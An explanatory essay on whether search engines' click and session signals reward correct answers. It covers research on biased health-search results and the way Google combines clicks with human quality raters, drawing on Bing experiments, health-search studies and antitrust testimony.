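Bing could still pursue revenue within limits set by users' behaviour. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a feature that let advertisers add extra links below their ads. The goal was to increase revenue per user without harming key measures of engagement. Revenue rose, but engagement got worse, probably because the ads took up more of the page. The team then reduced the average number of ads per query. The feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with no net harm to users by these measures. *A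 Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) calls a measure a guardrail when it doesn't define success but a team refuses to damage it much, such as the time a page takes to load.

### Why sessions per user rarely moves

Most experiments change little. Kohavi reports that fewer than a third of ideas improve the measure they were designed to improve, and that the share is lower still at Bing, where engineers have already made many of the easy improvements. Sessions per user has a further difficulty, which is that people differ enormously in how often they search. The margin of error for a percentage change between two equal groups is roughly

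2.8 × (σ / μ) / √n

where μ is the average number of sessions per user, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how much users differ) and n is the number of users in each group. If users average 10 sessions with a standard deviation of 12, a test with a million people in each group has a margin of about 0.33%. It would probably miss a change that cost the engine one session in a thousand.

Running a test for longer usually narrows the margin of error, because more users enter it. But Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key measures the margin on the percentage change did not shrink with time, and Dmitriev and colleagues say the same of many measures that count events per user. One likely reason is that the gap between frequent and occasional users widens as the test runs. If the average doubles from 10 to 20 sessions and the standard deviation doubles from 12 to 24,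 the ratio between them stays at 1.2, and the extra weeks barely narrow the margin.

This matters a lot for rare errors. Suppose 2% of sessions include a question about a medical treatment, and a ranking change makes the answer wrong in a tenth of them. If a tenth of the people who get a wrong answer find out, and each of them then skips one later session, sessions would fall by 0.02%. Bing would need about 277 million people in each group to reduce the margin of error to that size, assuming the same variation between users.

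Failure can even raise the session count. Someone who tries a software fix, restarts her computer an hour later and sees the same error will search again. The 30-minute limit has passed, so one unsolved problem counts as two sessions. A patient whose remedy isn't working may return to the engine every week. Kohavi and colleagues write that they would have used tasks per user instead of sessions if they had a good way to identify tasks. Counting tasks would remove some of this error. Budylin and colleagues distinguish measures of users' loyalty from measures of their activity, but a session count can reflect both.

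### Users who learn to ignore poor advertisements

Sessions per user might still respond to quality over a longer period than a typical test covers. The best evidence that users learn in this way comes from Google's advertising group. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) studied whether the ads people have seen change their willingness to click on later search ads. The paper calls a decline in willingness "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

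The researchers showed two groups different ads for months, then showed both groups the same ads and compared their clicks. During the trial, a group that sees more ads may click more simply because there are more to click, and this immediate effect can hide a small change in attitude. Once both groups saw the same ads, any remaining difference had to come from what they had experienced earlier.

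That method gives no result until the end, so the researchers added another comparison. Each day, they showed the experimental ads to a new random sample of users who normally saw the standard ads, and compared this sample with users who had seen the experimental ads all along. Both groups saw the same ads that day and differed only in the ads they had seen before, so the researchers could track users' learning as it happened.

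They followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click drifted towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves had roughly the form

change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where L is the eventual change and τ sets the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. If τ were 60 days (an invented figure), a two-week test would capture only 21% of the eventual change, while a three-month test would capture 78%.

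In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that whether people developed ad blindness or sightedness depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before, judged by the ad's relevance and the page it led to. The researchers had few data points because each required a study that usually lasted about three months. They also tracked browser cookies instead of identified people, and people who keep their cookies for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that an artefact of this kind would be unlikely to follow ad quality so consistently.

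In response to the results, Google in 2011 gave users' satisfaction after a click more weight in the formula that decides which ads appear. Over two years it also cut the number of ads on its mobile results pages by about half, and Hohnhold and colleagues say this benefited both users and the business. In this case users noticed poor quality and changed their behaviour, and the company found it profitable to respond. A company that looked only at short tests would have concluded that showing more ads increased revenue.

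The study is therefore a counterexample to the view that usage signals reward only what pleases people immediately. But people can learn unusually easily whether search ads are worth clicking, because the ads are labelled, people see them repeatedly, and they can tell within seconds of clicking that an ad is irrelevant. Neither part of Google's definition of quality required the advertiser's claims to be true. An ad for cinnamon capsules that leads to a fast, well-organised shop could score well on both parts, and a buyer who never discovers that the capsules don't control her diabetes has no reason to start ignoring ads.

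### Which errors leave a trace

Usage signals work best for detecting errors that searchers notice before they leave the search engine. Someone who clicks a dead link returns to the results within seconds. Someone who wanted songs about Florida and got the rapper Flo Rida will go back or add a word to the query. When a software fix fails at once, the searcher tries the next result or types the error message again. Any one of these actions is ambiguous, but thousands of similar ones will show engineers that a page has a problem.

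Errors that users discover later are harder for the engine to detect. The person who finds the shop closed may search for another one, but the engine can detect that the hours were wrong only if it connects that query with her earlier search. The connection is easier to make when a software fix fails, since the user is likely to type the same error message again, even the next day. If a user blames the engine and moves to a competitor, sessions per user will fall slightly, but that fall is hard to separate from declines that have other causes.

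These signals may not reveal a false claim about a treatment, because a reader who believes it can stay on the page and stop searching. They can also count against a correct answer. Suppose someone who hopes that cinnamon will help her diabetes opens the NCCIH fact sheet, sees the word "unclear" and goes back after 15 seconds. She then clicks on a supplement shop that promises to reverse the disease, reads for three minutes and closes the browser. Under the 30-second rule, the fact sheet counts as a failure and the shop as a success. Researchers can find out how often real health searches end this way only by checking the clicked pages against medical evidence.

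## Health searches: did satisfied clicks land on correct answers?

In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search*, Microsoft researcher Ryen White checked whether satisfied clicks landed on correct answers, using 674 yes-or-no medical questions on which two physicians agreed. Their answer was "yes" for 55% of the questions. A similar question, from his follow-up study *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* (2014), is "is congestive heart failure a heart attack?" Human judges labelled the answers in Bing's captions and pages. White then used logs from 2.3 million users to see which pages people clicked and, by the usual 30-second rule, which clicks satisfied them.

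| Page | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions whose answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Top result | 45% | 23% |
| First satisfied click | 50% | 28% |
| Last satisfied click | 52% | 29% |

Answering "yes" to every question would have been right 55% of the time, more often than either Bing's top result or the page where searchers ended up. The errors were concentrated in questions that the physicians answered "no". On those, about seven in ten satisfied clicks led to a page that did not give that answer.

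If "yes" questions also made up 55% of the searches, the overall figures imply that the top result was right on about 63% of them, the first satisfied click on 68% and the last on 71%. Searchers did a little better than the top result on both kinds of question. This favours the optimistic view of user behaviour, because a preference for "yes" answers would have raised accuracy on "yes" questions and lowered it on the others. But the gain was small, and if some top results gave no clear answer, part of it may have come from people moving on to any page that did, which would sometimes have been right.

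### A preference for "yes"

White also found that searchers skipped a caption that answered "no" and clicked one that answered "yes" five times as often as they did the reverse. They favoured positive information more than the physicians' answers could justify, although some preference for "yes" is reasonable when it is the right answer slightly more than half the time.

Joachims's comparison rule uses skips like these as training evidence. With the effect of rank largely removed, the searchers' preference for "yes" would have remained, and an engine trained on it would have moved "yes" pages up whether the claim was true or false.

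A low share of correct clicks may only mean that correct pages are scarce. But when someone skips a "no" caption, a page with that answer was available, higher on the list than the one they clicked.

### Adding up the clicks

Collecting more clicks helps only if the average click leans towards the right answer. Suppose an engine gives first place to whichever answer, "yes" or "no", attracts the majority of 11 satisfied clicks. Suppose also that the clicks are independent and that, on a "no" question, each is right 28% of the time. The majority is right only when at least six clicks are right:

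P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.28ᵏ × 0.72¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.058

The engine would answer about 6% of the "no" questions correctly, compared with 28% if it followed one random click. With 101 clicks, the chance of a correct majority is below one in 100,000. On "yes" questions, where the implied accuracy is 68% per click, more clicks make a correct majority more likely.

| Clicks the engine adds up | Right on "yes" questions | Right on "no" questions | Right overall |
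|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 28% | 50% |
| 11 | 90% | 6% | 52% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 55% |

As clicks accumulate, the engine eventually answers "yes" to every question. Its overall accuracy rises slightly, so an engineer who looked only at the average would see an improvement, even though the engine was getting almost every question with a correct answer of "no" wrong.

This illustration is simpler than a real search engine, which doesn't choose answers by majority vote and combines clicks with many other signals. It also assumes that people click independently, which they don't when they see the same list of results. Most importantly, it assumes that every "no" question has the same 28% chance of a correct click. Some questions will be easier than others, and adding up the clicks on each question favours the answer that most of its searchers choose. The outcome therefore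 depends on the share of "no" questions on which most people click correctly. With an average of 28%, that share can't exceed 56%, and it is probably much lower.

### Where the lean towards "yes" begins

The skew may also come from the search engine itself. In *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, White and Hassan (2014) studied this using questions about medical treatments and the conclusions of authoritative medical sources. They analysed search logs, examined results far down the lists and paid online workers to judge captions and pages. They found that the engine's index already held a skewed selection of pages, and that particular ranking signals and query words supported the skew. The results amplified biases that searchers seemed to have already.

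Pogacar and colleagues report the size of the skew from the same research. Among the top ten results for a treatment, an average of 80.7% said that it helped, 12.3% called the evidence inconclusive and 7.0% said that it did not help. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search* (Hashavit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of what the medical evidence supports. For that paper, a later group of physicians read the Cochrane reviews of 234 treatments, most of them from White and Hassan's list. They judged 48% effective, 36% inconclusive and 16% ineffective, counting a treatment as effective even when the favourable evidence was only preliminary. The two lists of treatments differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap between 81% and 48%.

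One likely reason is that few people have cause to publish a page saying that a treatment doesn't work. Sellers of a useless remedy will write about it, while hospitals usually don't mention it. For some treatments in their experiment, Pogacar and colleagues had trouble finding eight pages stating that the treatment was unhelpful, so they filled the remaining places with pages that only listed side effects or possible harms.

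Query words such as "can" and "help" contribute to the skew, according to White and Horvitz in *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*. A person who asks whether something "can help" is using words that a favourable page is likely to contain, so an engine that matches words will tend to find that page.

An engine could therefore return mostly "yes" pages before anyone had clicked on them. The best evidence that clicks make matters worse comes from a different type of health search, in which people type in a symptom. *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search* (White and Horvitz, 2013) found that for "chest pain", two of Bing's top three captions contained potentially alarming material, such as a list that ran from heart attack to collapsed lung. Searchers spent longer on captions that mentioned serious conditions and clicked them significantly more often, whatever their rank.

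Results with alarming captions also tended to rank near the top. White and Horvitz found a significant mismatch between those captions and the pages behind them, and attributed much of the high ranking to what the engine had learned from clicks on captions. This is an inference from the pattern of results, since they do not describe an experiment that turned the click signal off. The pattern is consistent with a feedback loop in which people click an alarming caption, the engine moves the result up, and more people see it and click.

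An alarming page can be accurate, since some people with chest pain do need an ambulance, but it can still mislead searchers about how likely a serious cause is. In earlier work, White and Horvitz found that 37% of the top 100 results for chest pain mentioned heart attack, although a heart attack is an unlikely cause of chest pain without other symptoms. In another of their studies, about a quarter of searchers said they had assumed the results were ordered by likelihood. White and Horvitz suggest that search engines should give less weight to clicks that seem to come from anxiety. That would require treating some clicks as bad evidence, which an engine can't learn to do from the clicks alone.

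### What searchers believed beforehand

People usually have an opinion on a medical question before they search. In *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, White asked participants what they thought the answer was before and after they searched. Searching changed their beliefs only slightly, and the changes were more likely to be towards "yes". Changing the order and availability of answers in the results could shift some beliefs, but strongly held ones were hard to change, and showing people unwelcome information could be counterproductive.

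Even when White arranged the results to favour the truth, participants answered correctly less often when the truth was "no". Pogacar and colleagues report that participants were correct up to 74.9% of the time when the truth was "yes", but at most 63.1% of the time when it was "no". The 63.1% came from results that leaned towards "no" and placed every "no" page above every "yes" page.

White and Horvitz followed beliefs more closely. They recruited people online to search for answers to questions about treatments that Cochrane had reviewed, and asked for their beliefs and confidence before, during and after each search. Participants' behaviour strongly favoured what they already believed. Most search results favour treatments, which could have explained this, so the researchers repeated the study while controlling the number and ranking of favourable results. Participants still favoured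 their prior beliefs. They were also significantly overconfident, which affected how much they changed their minds.

White and Horvitz then built models to estimate what a person would believe after a search. The models performed well using only the person's behaviour and the content of the pages, with no questions about the person's beliefs. Behaviour during a health search therefore helps predict the searcher's final opinion, but the researchers still needed Cochrane to determine whether that opinion was correct.

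### When researchers chose the results

In search logs, what people wanted to believe is hard to separate from what the engine showed them. Pogacar and colleagues separated the two by choosing the results themselves. They had 60 university students judge ten treatments each. For two treatments, the students saw no search results. For the other eight, they saw a page of ten results that were mostly correct or mostly incorrect, with the first correct result at either rank 1 or rank 3.

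| Results shown | Correct answers | Answers opposite to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten incorrect, first correct one at rank 3 | 23% | 41% |
| Eight of ten incorrect, first correct one at rank 1 | 23% | 35% |
| No results | 43% | 20% |
| Eight of ten correct, first correct one at rank 3 | 59% | 13% |
| Eight of ten correct, first correct one at rank 1 | 70% | 6% |

People who answered from memory were right 43% of the time. Accuracy fell to 23% among participants who saw mostly incorrect results and rose to an average of 65% among those who saw mostly correct ones. The mostly incorrect pages still included two correct results, one of them always in the top three. The balance of correct and incorrect results mattered far more than whether the first result was correct, and the effect of rank on accuracy was not statistically significant.

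Cinnamon was the extreme case. Half of those who saw no results said that cinnamon doesn't help diabetes, which the study counted as correct. Only 38% of those who saw mostly correct results said so, and none of those who saw mostly incorrect ones did. Each of these figures comes from 24 people or fewer, and some of the wrong answers may have been "inconclusive". But mostly correct results raised accuracy from 8% to 79% on whether caffeine helps asthma, which few people would guess it does.

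Clicks could still reward correct pages if a well-informed minority resisted the incorrect ones. The experiment gives this idea limited support. Among people who saw mostly incorrect results, those who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. But even the more knowledgeable group did no better than people who saw no results.

Participants also clicked more when they answered correctly (3.73 clicks on average) than when they chose the opposite of the truth (3.02), a statistically significant difference. People who looked at more pages may have been working harder to resolve a disagreement between the pages. An engine that treats a short search as a sign of success would tend to rate the searches that ended in the wrong belief as more successful.

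Participants in the experiment might have been careless, or might have repeated the most common answer to please the researchers. Ghenai, Smucker and Clarke (2020), in *A Think-Aloud Study to Understand Factors Affecting Online Health Search*, repeated the experiment with 16 people who spoke their thoughts aloud. These participants worked carefully, but the search results still swayed them. They were right 67% of the time with mostly correct results and 32% of the time with mostly incorrect ones.

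Their comments suggest that this was because many of them considered what most of the results said, which 13 of the 16 afterwards called important. They also looked for signs of authority and quality. Counting sources is sensible when the sources are independent and usually right, but search results are often neither. If the engine ranks by clicks, the count is also circular, because earlier searchers' clicks partly determine which results people see.

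*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023) is more encouraging. Across three studies, 3,196 people saw imitation Google results pages about Covid-19, picked a result to click and then rated how trustworthy some of the results were. On some pages, one of the top three results contained misinformation. Participants trusted that result much less than the accurate ones, however high it appeared, and it did not lower their trust in the accurate results below it. They clicked higher results more often but did not trust them more.

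These findings are compatible with those of Pogacar and colleagues. Williams-Ceci and colleagues placed at most one false result among accurate ones from established medical websites that agreed with the scientific consensus, so someone who followed the majority of results would have reached the right conclusion. In Pogacar and colleagues' experiment, the majority was often wrong. Many participants could also recognise a false claim about Covid-19 vaccines because the vaccines had been discussed so intensely in public, whereas few people already know whether probiotics help with eczema.

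Rank influenced what participants clicked but not what they trusted, so asking them to rate a result provided information that a search engine could not get from their clicks. A general warning that the sources might be unreliable lowered trust in the accurate results but not in the misinformation.

People don't always spot misinformation on familiar topics such as vaccination. Allam and colleagues (2014) found that participants who were more exposed to antivaccination websites knew less about vaccination afterwards, feared side effects more and acknowledged fewer of the benefits.

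### Wrong answers from reputable sites

Hashavit and colleagues recruited 117 participants online and gave each of them four or five short stories about a friend who was considering a treatment. Participants could use any search engine and as many queries as they liked, and had to answer "yes", "no", "maybe" or "don't know". A correct answer earned 20 cents and a wrong one cost 20 cents. At least two physicians set the correct answer for each treatment after reading its Cochrane review.

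One query was enough to find relevant pages for 87% of the questions. Participants replied "don't know" five times. Of their other answers, 47% were correct, 34% overestimated the treatment, and 19% underestimated it.

| Physicians' verdict | Answered "no" | Answered "maybe" | Answered "yes" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 68 | 70 | 56 | 35% |
| Inconclusive | 27 | 70 | 60 | 45% |
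| Effective | 18 | 55 | 116 | 61% |

Participants called an ineffective treatment effective in 29% of cases and an effective one ineffective in only 10%. Education and age made no significant difference. In a small side experiment, the researchers rewrote stories to suggest that the treatment didn't work. Participants still typed neutral queries, such as "melatonin and dementia", and performed about the same.

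This result counts against the argument that searchers don't need to judge claims because they can judge sources. These people chose respectable sources. They took 31% of their answers from PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, and 12% from Cochrane, followed by Healthline, WebMD and the Mayo Clinic. Answers from PubMed, the most scholarly of the popular choices, had the lowest accuracy and the most overestimation, though the samples for individual sites were small.

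Hashavit and colleagues examined PubMed separately and found the same lean toward calling treatments effective. They collected 1,778 papers about 170 treatments and asked annotators with a science education to record each abstract's conclusion. Of the papers, 68% said that the treatment could be effective, 17% were inconclusive and 15% were negative. The majority view of the papers was "effective" for 120 of the 170 treatments, but the physicians had judged only 70 effective. For the 30 ineffective treatments, the majority was right 13 times. This is the same problem as in the clicking example, but with real votes. A Cochrane review avoids it by weighing the quality of each trial instead of just counting abstracts.

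Some of the mistakes are understandable. The physicians judged melatonin ineffective for dementia, but one participant justified a different answer by citing the Mayo Clinic's statement that it "might help improve sleep and reduce sundowning" (confusion and agitation late in the day). Someone whose relative sleeps badly might find "maybe" a more useful answer. The page was relevant, came from an authority and may have been accurate about these symptoms, but the participant drew a broader conclusion than it supported.

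### How well the figures hold up

The percentages in these studies depend partly on which questions the researchers selected. Hashavit and colleagues gave people roughly equal numbers of effective, inconclusive and ineffective treatments, but in their larger list of 234, effective treatments were three times as common as ineffective ones. If participants had faced that mix and been as accurate on each type as they were in the study, their overall accuracy would have been about 51% instead of 47%, because a tendency to answer "yes" leads to fewer errors when "yes" is more often correct. None of the figures applies to all health searches, since many people are looking for other information, such as a clinic's address or the side effects of a drug they already take.

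The reference answers are imperfect too. White kept only questions on which two physicians agreed, which excludes questions that divide doctors. The two physicians could also both be wrong. But labeling errors probably explain little of the low accuracy. Even if a tenth of his "no" answers were wrong, and searchers had found the right answer to all of those questions, the accuracy of first satisfied clicks on "no" questions would rise from 28% to 38% at most. Verdicts on treatments are more debatable, as with cinnamon, and Hashavit and colleagues dropped 13 of their original 262 questions because no two physicians chose the same grade.

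Participants in experiments, such as students and paid online workers, also have less at stake than patients, and might accept an answer that they would question if their own health depended on it. But White's logs recorded people who were searching for their own reasons, and those people also ended up on pages with the wrong answer about half the time.

White's 52% and Hashavit's 47% measure different things. White measured the answer on the last satisfying page, while Hashavit and colleagues measured what people concluded. The rates expected from guessing also differ, because White's questions had two possible answers and the later study's had three, so guessing would be right half the time in the first and a third of the time in the second. The later study confirms that searchers on ordinary engines still overestimated how well treatments worked in 2021, but it can't show whether the engines'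 results had become more accurate since 2013.

Bing and Google had since introduced information boxes, partly to counter misinformation. Abroms and Yom-Tov (2022), in *The Role of Information Boxes in Search Engine Results for Symptom Searches*, analysed 28,552 Bing searches for 17 common symptoms from late 2019. In 64% of them, users saw a box with material that Bing had selected from sources it considered trustworthy. Such a box can give a correct answer to someone who would otherwise have clicked a misleading caption.

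White's percentages describe Bing in the early 2010s and shouldn't be used to estimate the accuracy of a current engine. Updating them would mean repeating his procedure on today's results pages, comparing physicians' answers with real searchers' behaviour. The causes of the old figures are more likely to have lasted, because they depend on what people publish and what they hope to read, and adding a box with the correct answer to the results page wouldn't necessarily change either.

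The boxes also make clicks less informative. When Bing showed a box together with ads and both of its types of web result, users spent about a quarter of their time on the box, but 59% clicked nothing on the page. Many boxes had no links. Abroms and Yom-Tov did not check whether the information in the boxes was accurate, and, as with other searches that end without a click, this can't be determined from the log.

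## Human quality raters and the ranking of trustworthy sources

Google records billions of clicks and also pays about 16,000 people around the world to grade search results. Pandu Nayak, the company's vice president for search, explained their work when he testified in the antitrust case in October 2023. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* summarises his testimony and reproduces internal slides from the trial. Google uses the raters' grades to calculate its main measure of search quality, the Information Satisfaction (IS) score.

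One presentation compared this data with clicks. Google had about 1 million ratings and about 100 billion clicks, and it could find patterns in the clicks that raters could hardly have found. For example, when people typed "dr" followed by other words, Google was ranking pages with "DVM" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in the title too low. Google's set of 15,000 rated queries contained only a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million.

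The same presentation said that showing people what they want to click is "NOT the ultimate goal of web ranking", because it would promote clickbait, pornography and appealing but irrelevant pages, and would push official pages down. It still described this as close to the goal. It said Google's strategy for years had been to predict what people would click, move those results up, and then patch problems with page quality and relevance. That suggests a heavier reliance on clicks than Nayak's later remark that Google avoids simply predicting them. The two descriptions can both be right if the patches fix enough of those problems, and Google uses raters to check whether they do.

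### Navboost and the page-quality score

Navboost, the signal that counts clicks, dates from 2005 or earlier. Google's engineers call it a memorisation system because it stores what people did before, and one of them, Eric Lehman, described it in court as "just a giant table". A hypothetical entry might record that people who typed "cinnamon diabetes" on a phone clicked the NCCIH fact sheet 300 times and the supplement shop 900 times. Navboost can't help a page that nobody has clicked. In its September 2025 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that Navboost's 13 months of data equal more than 17 years of Bing's.

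Google measures page quality separately. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) contains notes of a conversation with Hyung-Jin Kim, who spent years developing Navboost and founded Google's page-quality team. The notes define page quality, which Google calls Q* ("Q star"), as "the notion of trustworthiness". Kim started the team 17 years before the call, in about 2008, when content farms had become a huge problem. These sites paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. Google wanted the team to work out which source was authoritative. Kim said page quality is still what people complain about most, and that AI is making the problem worse.

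Kim also said that Google judges a page's relevance to a query by combining the links that point to the page, the words on it, and how long earlier searchers stayed before going back to the results. A content farm could do reasonably well on the last two by publishing an article for almost every phrase people type. A student who knew nothing about diabetes could write a readable page about cinnamon, and a reader who knew no more might stay on it for several minutes.

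The page-quality score relies much less on user behaviour. The court found that Google builds its quality measures largely from sources other than user data, although some smaller components use it. One important input is PageRank, which Kim described as a measure of distance from a known good source. A page linked from a trusted medical site is one step away, and a page linked from that one is two steps away. Someone has to decide which sources are good before Google can measure the distance, so PageRank begins with a judgement about authority.

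According to Kim, the score depends mostly on the site and stays largely the same across queries. This makes it useful against content farms, but less useful for telling a correct page from an incorrect one on the same site. NCCIH's fact sheet and its newsletter, which describe the evidence on cinnamon differently, would probably get similar scores.

Google can answer some simple factual questions without ranking pages. It stores information about people, places and things, including shops' opening hours, in a database called the Knowledge Graph. According to the court's opinion, the shop usually supplies its own hours, or a member of the public submits them. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, testified that clicks and queries play no particularly meaningful role in building the database. Opening hours are among the easiest facts for searchers to check, but even here Google uses submitted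 information instead of inferring the answer from searchers' behaviour.

### What Google asks raters to judge

Raters mainly assign two scores. The Needs Met score measures how well a result serves the person who typed the query, on a five-level scale from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets". The Page Quality score measures how well a page achieves its purpose, from "Lowest" to "Highest". A page can do well on one and badly on the other. For someone who asked about cinnamon, the hospital's diet guide would score high on Page Quality but low on Needs Met.

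Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the 182-page manual for raters, sets out the page-quality task in this order:

1. Work out why the page exists. A page with a harmful purpose, or one that deceives people about its purpose, gets the Lowest rating.
2. Consider whether it could cause harm. Harmful, untrustworthy and spammy pages also get the Lowest rating.
3. Otherwise, rate how well the page achieves its purpose. Raters consider the effort, originality and skill behind the content, the reputation of the site and its author, and how far they can trust the page.

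Google applies a stricter standard to "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which could seriously affect someone's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. To decide whether a topic qualifies, raters ask whether a careful person would look for an expert, whether even a small error could do harm, and whether most people would be content with a friend's opinion. In Google's examples, when to go to the emergency room clearly qualifies, how often to replace a toothbrush may qualify, and how often to wash jeans doesn't. Whether cinnamon treats diabetes would almost certainly qualify.

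The standard raters should apply also depends on the type of page. Google wants them to value a sincere forum discussion where patients describe coping with liver cancer, but to expect information about treatments and life expectancy to come from experts.

Google's paid raters must research the site's reputation in every page-quality task. Google tells them to search for the site's name while excluding the site's own pages, to find out what others think of it. For medical and similar topics, they should rely on what experts in the field say. This research gives raters an advantage over ordinary users, who are unlikely to check the source and date of health information they find online, according to Pew Research Center surveys reported in Susannah Fox's *Health Sites* (2010).

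### How raters handle factual claims

Google asks raters to judge informational pages partly on whether they are factually accurate and, on health and similar topics, whether they agree with well-established expert consensus. A page that makes a harmful claim against that consensus, such as Google's example that lemons cure cancer, should get the Lowest rating even if it comes from an official or expert source.

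But Google asks raters to spend only a few minutes examining a page's main content and to research its claims "to the extent the task time allows". If a claim seems wildly improbable and they can't verify it from independent, trustworthy sources, they should treat it as unsubstantiated. They shouldn't penalise trivial errors or claims that are reasonably debatable because there is no single established answer.

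Raters following these instructions might rate pages about cinnamon as shown below. The shop, the forum post and the hospital blog are invented, and the ratings are only an interpretation of Google's instructions.

| Page | What would matter most to a rater | Likely page quality | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement shop: "Cinnamon reverses diabetes" | Could persuade someone to abandon treatment | Lowest | No |
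| Anonymous forum post that summarises the Cochrane review faithfully | Medical information from someone with no known expertise | Low or Medium | Yes |
| NCCIH fact sheet: benefit "unclear" | A government health institute that describes the evidence cautiously | High or Highest | Yes |
| Hospital blog: "Cinnamon capsules lower HbA1c" | Good reputation and a plausible claim | High, unless the rater looks up the trials | No |

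Raters should therefore catch the shop's page, which clicks and long visits might have rewarded. This matters because the most extreme claims can do the most harm. Raters are more likely to miss the error on the hospital blog. They would know the claim was wrong if they found the Cochrane review, but nothing about the page would make them suspicious enough to look.

### How ratings affect rankings

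Raters' scores don't directly influence ranking, as Google (2023) repeated when it announced simpler definitions for the Needs Met scale. Google explains in its guidelines that people could never rate every page on the web. It uses the ratings to measure how well its systems work and to give those systems examples of helpful and unhelpful results to learn from.

Nayak described the first use in his testimony. Google might draw 15,000 queries that people have typed and have raters grade the results. When an engineer proposes a change to the ranking, Google runs the same queries through the new version. Most changes affect only a few results, and raters have already graded many of the pages that appear. Raters grade the rest, and Google compares the IS scores of the two versions. Engineers also look at queries with low scores to find out what is going wrong.

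Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the IS score by about half a point, which he called a significant difference.

An average of this kind can hide errors on a small group of queries, but raters' grades make those errors easier to find than usage signals do. Suppose that 2% of the 15,000 queries, or 300, concern medical treatments, and that a change makes the results wrong for 30 of them. If raters notice and take 20 points off each, the overall average falls by

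30 × 20 / 15,000 = 0.04 points,

less than a tenth of the loss from removing Wikipedia. But the average for the 300 medical queries falls by 2 points. An engineer who looks at those queries separately will see it at once, whereas Bing would have needed hundreds of millions of users to detect a similar problem from the number of sessions per user. If the raters don't notice the errors, though, neither average changes.

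Google can also set up its ranking signals using ratings. Kim explained that engineers usually pass a raw measurement through a curve, such as

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − m))

where x is the measurement and m is the midpoint of the curve. If m is 4, a page with a measurement of 2 scores 0.12 and a page with a measurement of 6 scores 0.88. If an engineer moves the midpoint to 6, the second page's score falls to 0.50. Engineers can choose the midpoint by hand, but for most signals they use regression, a statistical method for finding the values that best fit the data. That data includes the content of pages, users' clicks and raters' labels. Raters can therefore influence the score of a page that none of them has seen.

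Kim said Google prefers these hand-built signals because engineers can see what went wrong and fix it. They can also change how a signal treats unusual cases, for example when a bad result attracts public attention. He considered Microsoft's more complex machine-learning systems harder to fix.

### RankEmbed and other systems trained on ratings

RankEmbed, the signal that matches queries and pages by meaning, learns from searchers and raters together. To compare a query's list of numbers with a page's, it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a query of (0.8, 0.6) and a page of (0.7, 0.7) would give

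0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.98

while a page of (0.9, −0.1) would give 0.66. The first page is the closer match. Real lists are much longer, and training adjusts how the system produces them, so that good results for a query get high totals.

The court found that RankEmbed's training data comes from two main sources, a portion of 70 days of search logs and the scores that human raters give to results. (Nayak mentioned a sample from a single month, perhaps for a different version.) Google trains the newer version, RankEmbedBERT, on queries, pages and clicks, and then fine-tunes it on the raters' scores, known as IS ratings. RankEmbed produced better results than earlier ranking models with only a hundredth of the data. Nayak testified that RankEmbedBERT had a very strong impact and was particularly helpful for rare queries. These statements describe the whole system, so they don't show how much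 of the improvement came from the raters.

Like a word-matching formula, RankEmbed may give similar scores to pages that make opposite claims about cinnamon, but training can raise the score of one page if searchers or raters consistently prefer it. On health questions, the two groups may prefer different pages, because searchers tend to click the page that answers "yes", while raters have instructions to favour expert consensus. Which page scores higher would depend on how much weight Google gives each group and how often raters recognise the false claim.

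Google also fine-tunes two other ranking systems, RankBrain and DeepRank, on IS ratings. Nayak said that RankBrain can't be trained on rater data alone. He also thought it risky to let such systems do all the ranking, because they would be very hard to control.

When engineers both train and test a system on ratings, a higher score may mean only that the system has become better at predicting raters. At the trial, Professor Douglas Oard presented a slide headed "Teaching to the Test: Google Trains Using IS, Bing Does Not". Google can reduce this risk by testing on queries left out of training. It also tested ranking changes on live traffic whenever possible, measuring clicks followed by long visits, adjusted for position. These experiments can help show whether raters have misjudged what searchers want, but they can't show whether raters and searchers have accepted the same false claim.

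### Google's turns towards authority

In August 2009, Google began placing links to a few chosen health sites above its ordinary results. A search for "high blood pressure" might return links to the Mayo Clinic, WebMD, A.D.A.M. and MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's site for patients. In a statement that Fox published, Roni Zeiger of Google Health said the company had decided to offer one source each from a government health agency, a medical institution and a commercial site. None of the sites paid for its place. Google had chosen them for their authority, but it planned to judge the feature by studying how users liked the choices.

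Bing launched a similar box of Mayo Clinic links in January 2010. Fox thought that such features might help people who don't check sources, but she also described how they could hurt smaller sites. NC Health Info, a low-budget site run by librarians in North Carolina, had been among Google's top results for some health searches and was now ranking lower. An engine that ranks well-known institutions highest will often be right, but it may hide an accurate page published by a little-known source.

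Google's next large change, the Panda update of February 2011, targeted content farms by lowering the ranking of low-quality sites. Google said the update noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, at first only in the United States. It also compared Panda's results with data from a browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. Google had not used this data in the update, but Panda addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites.

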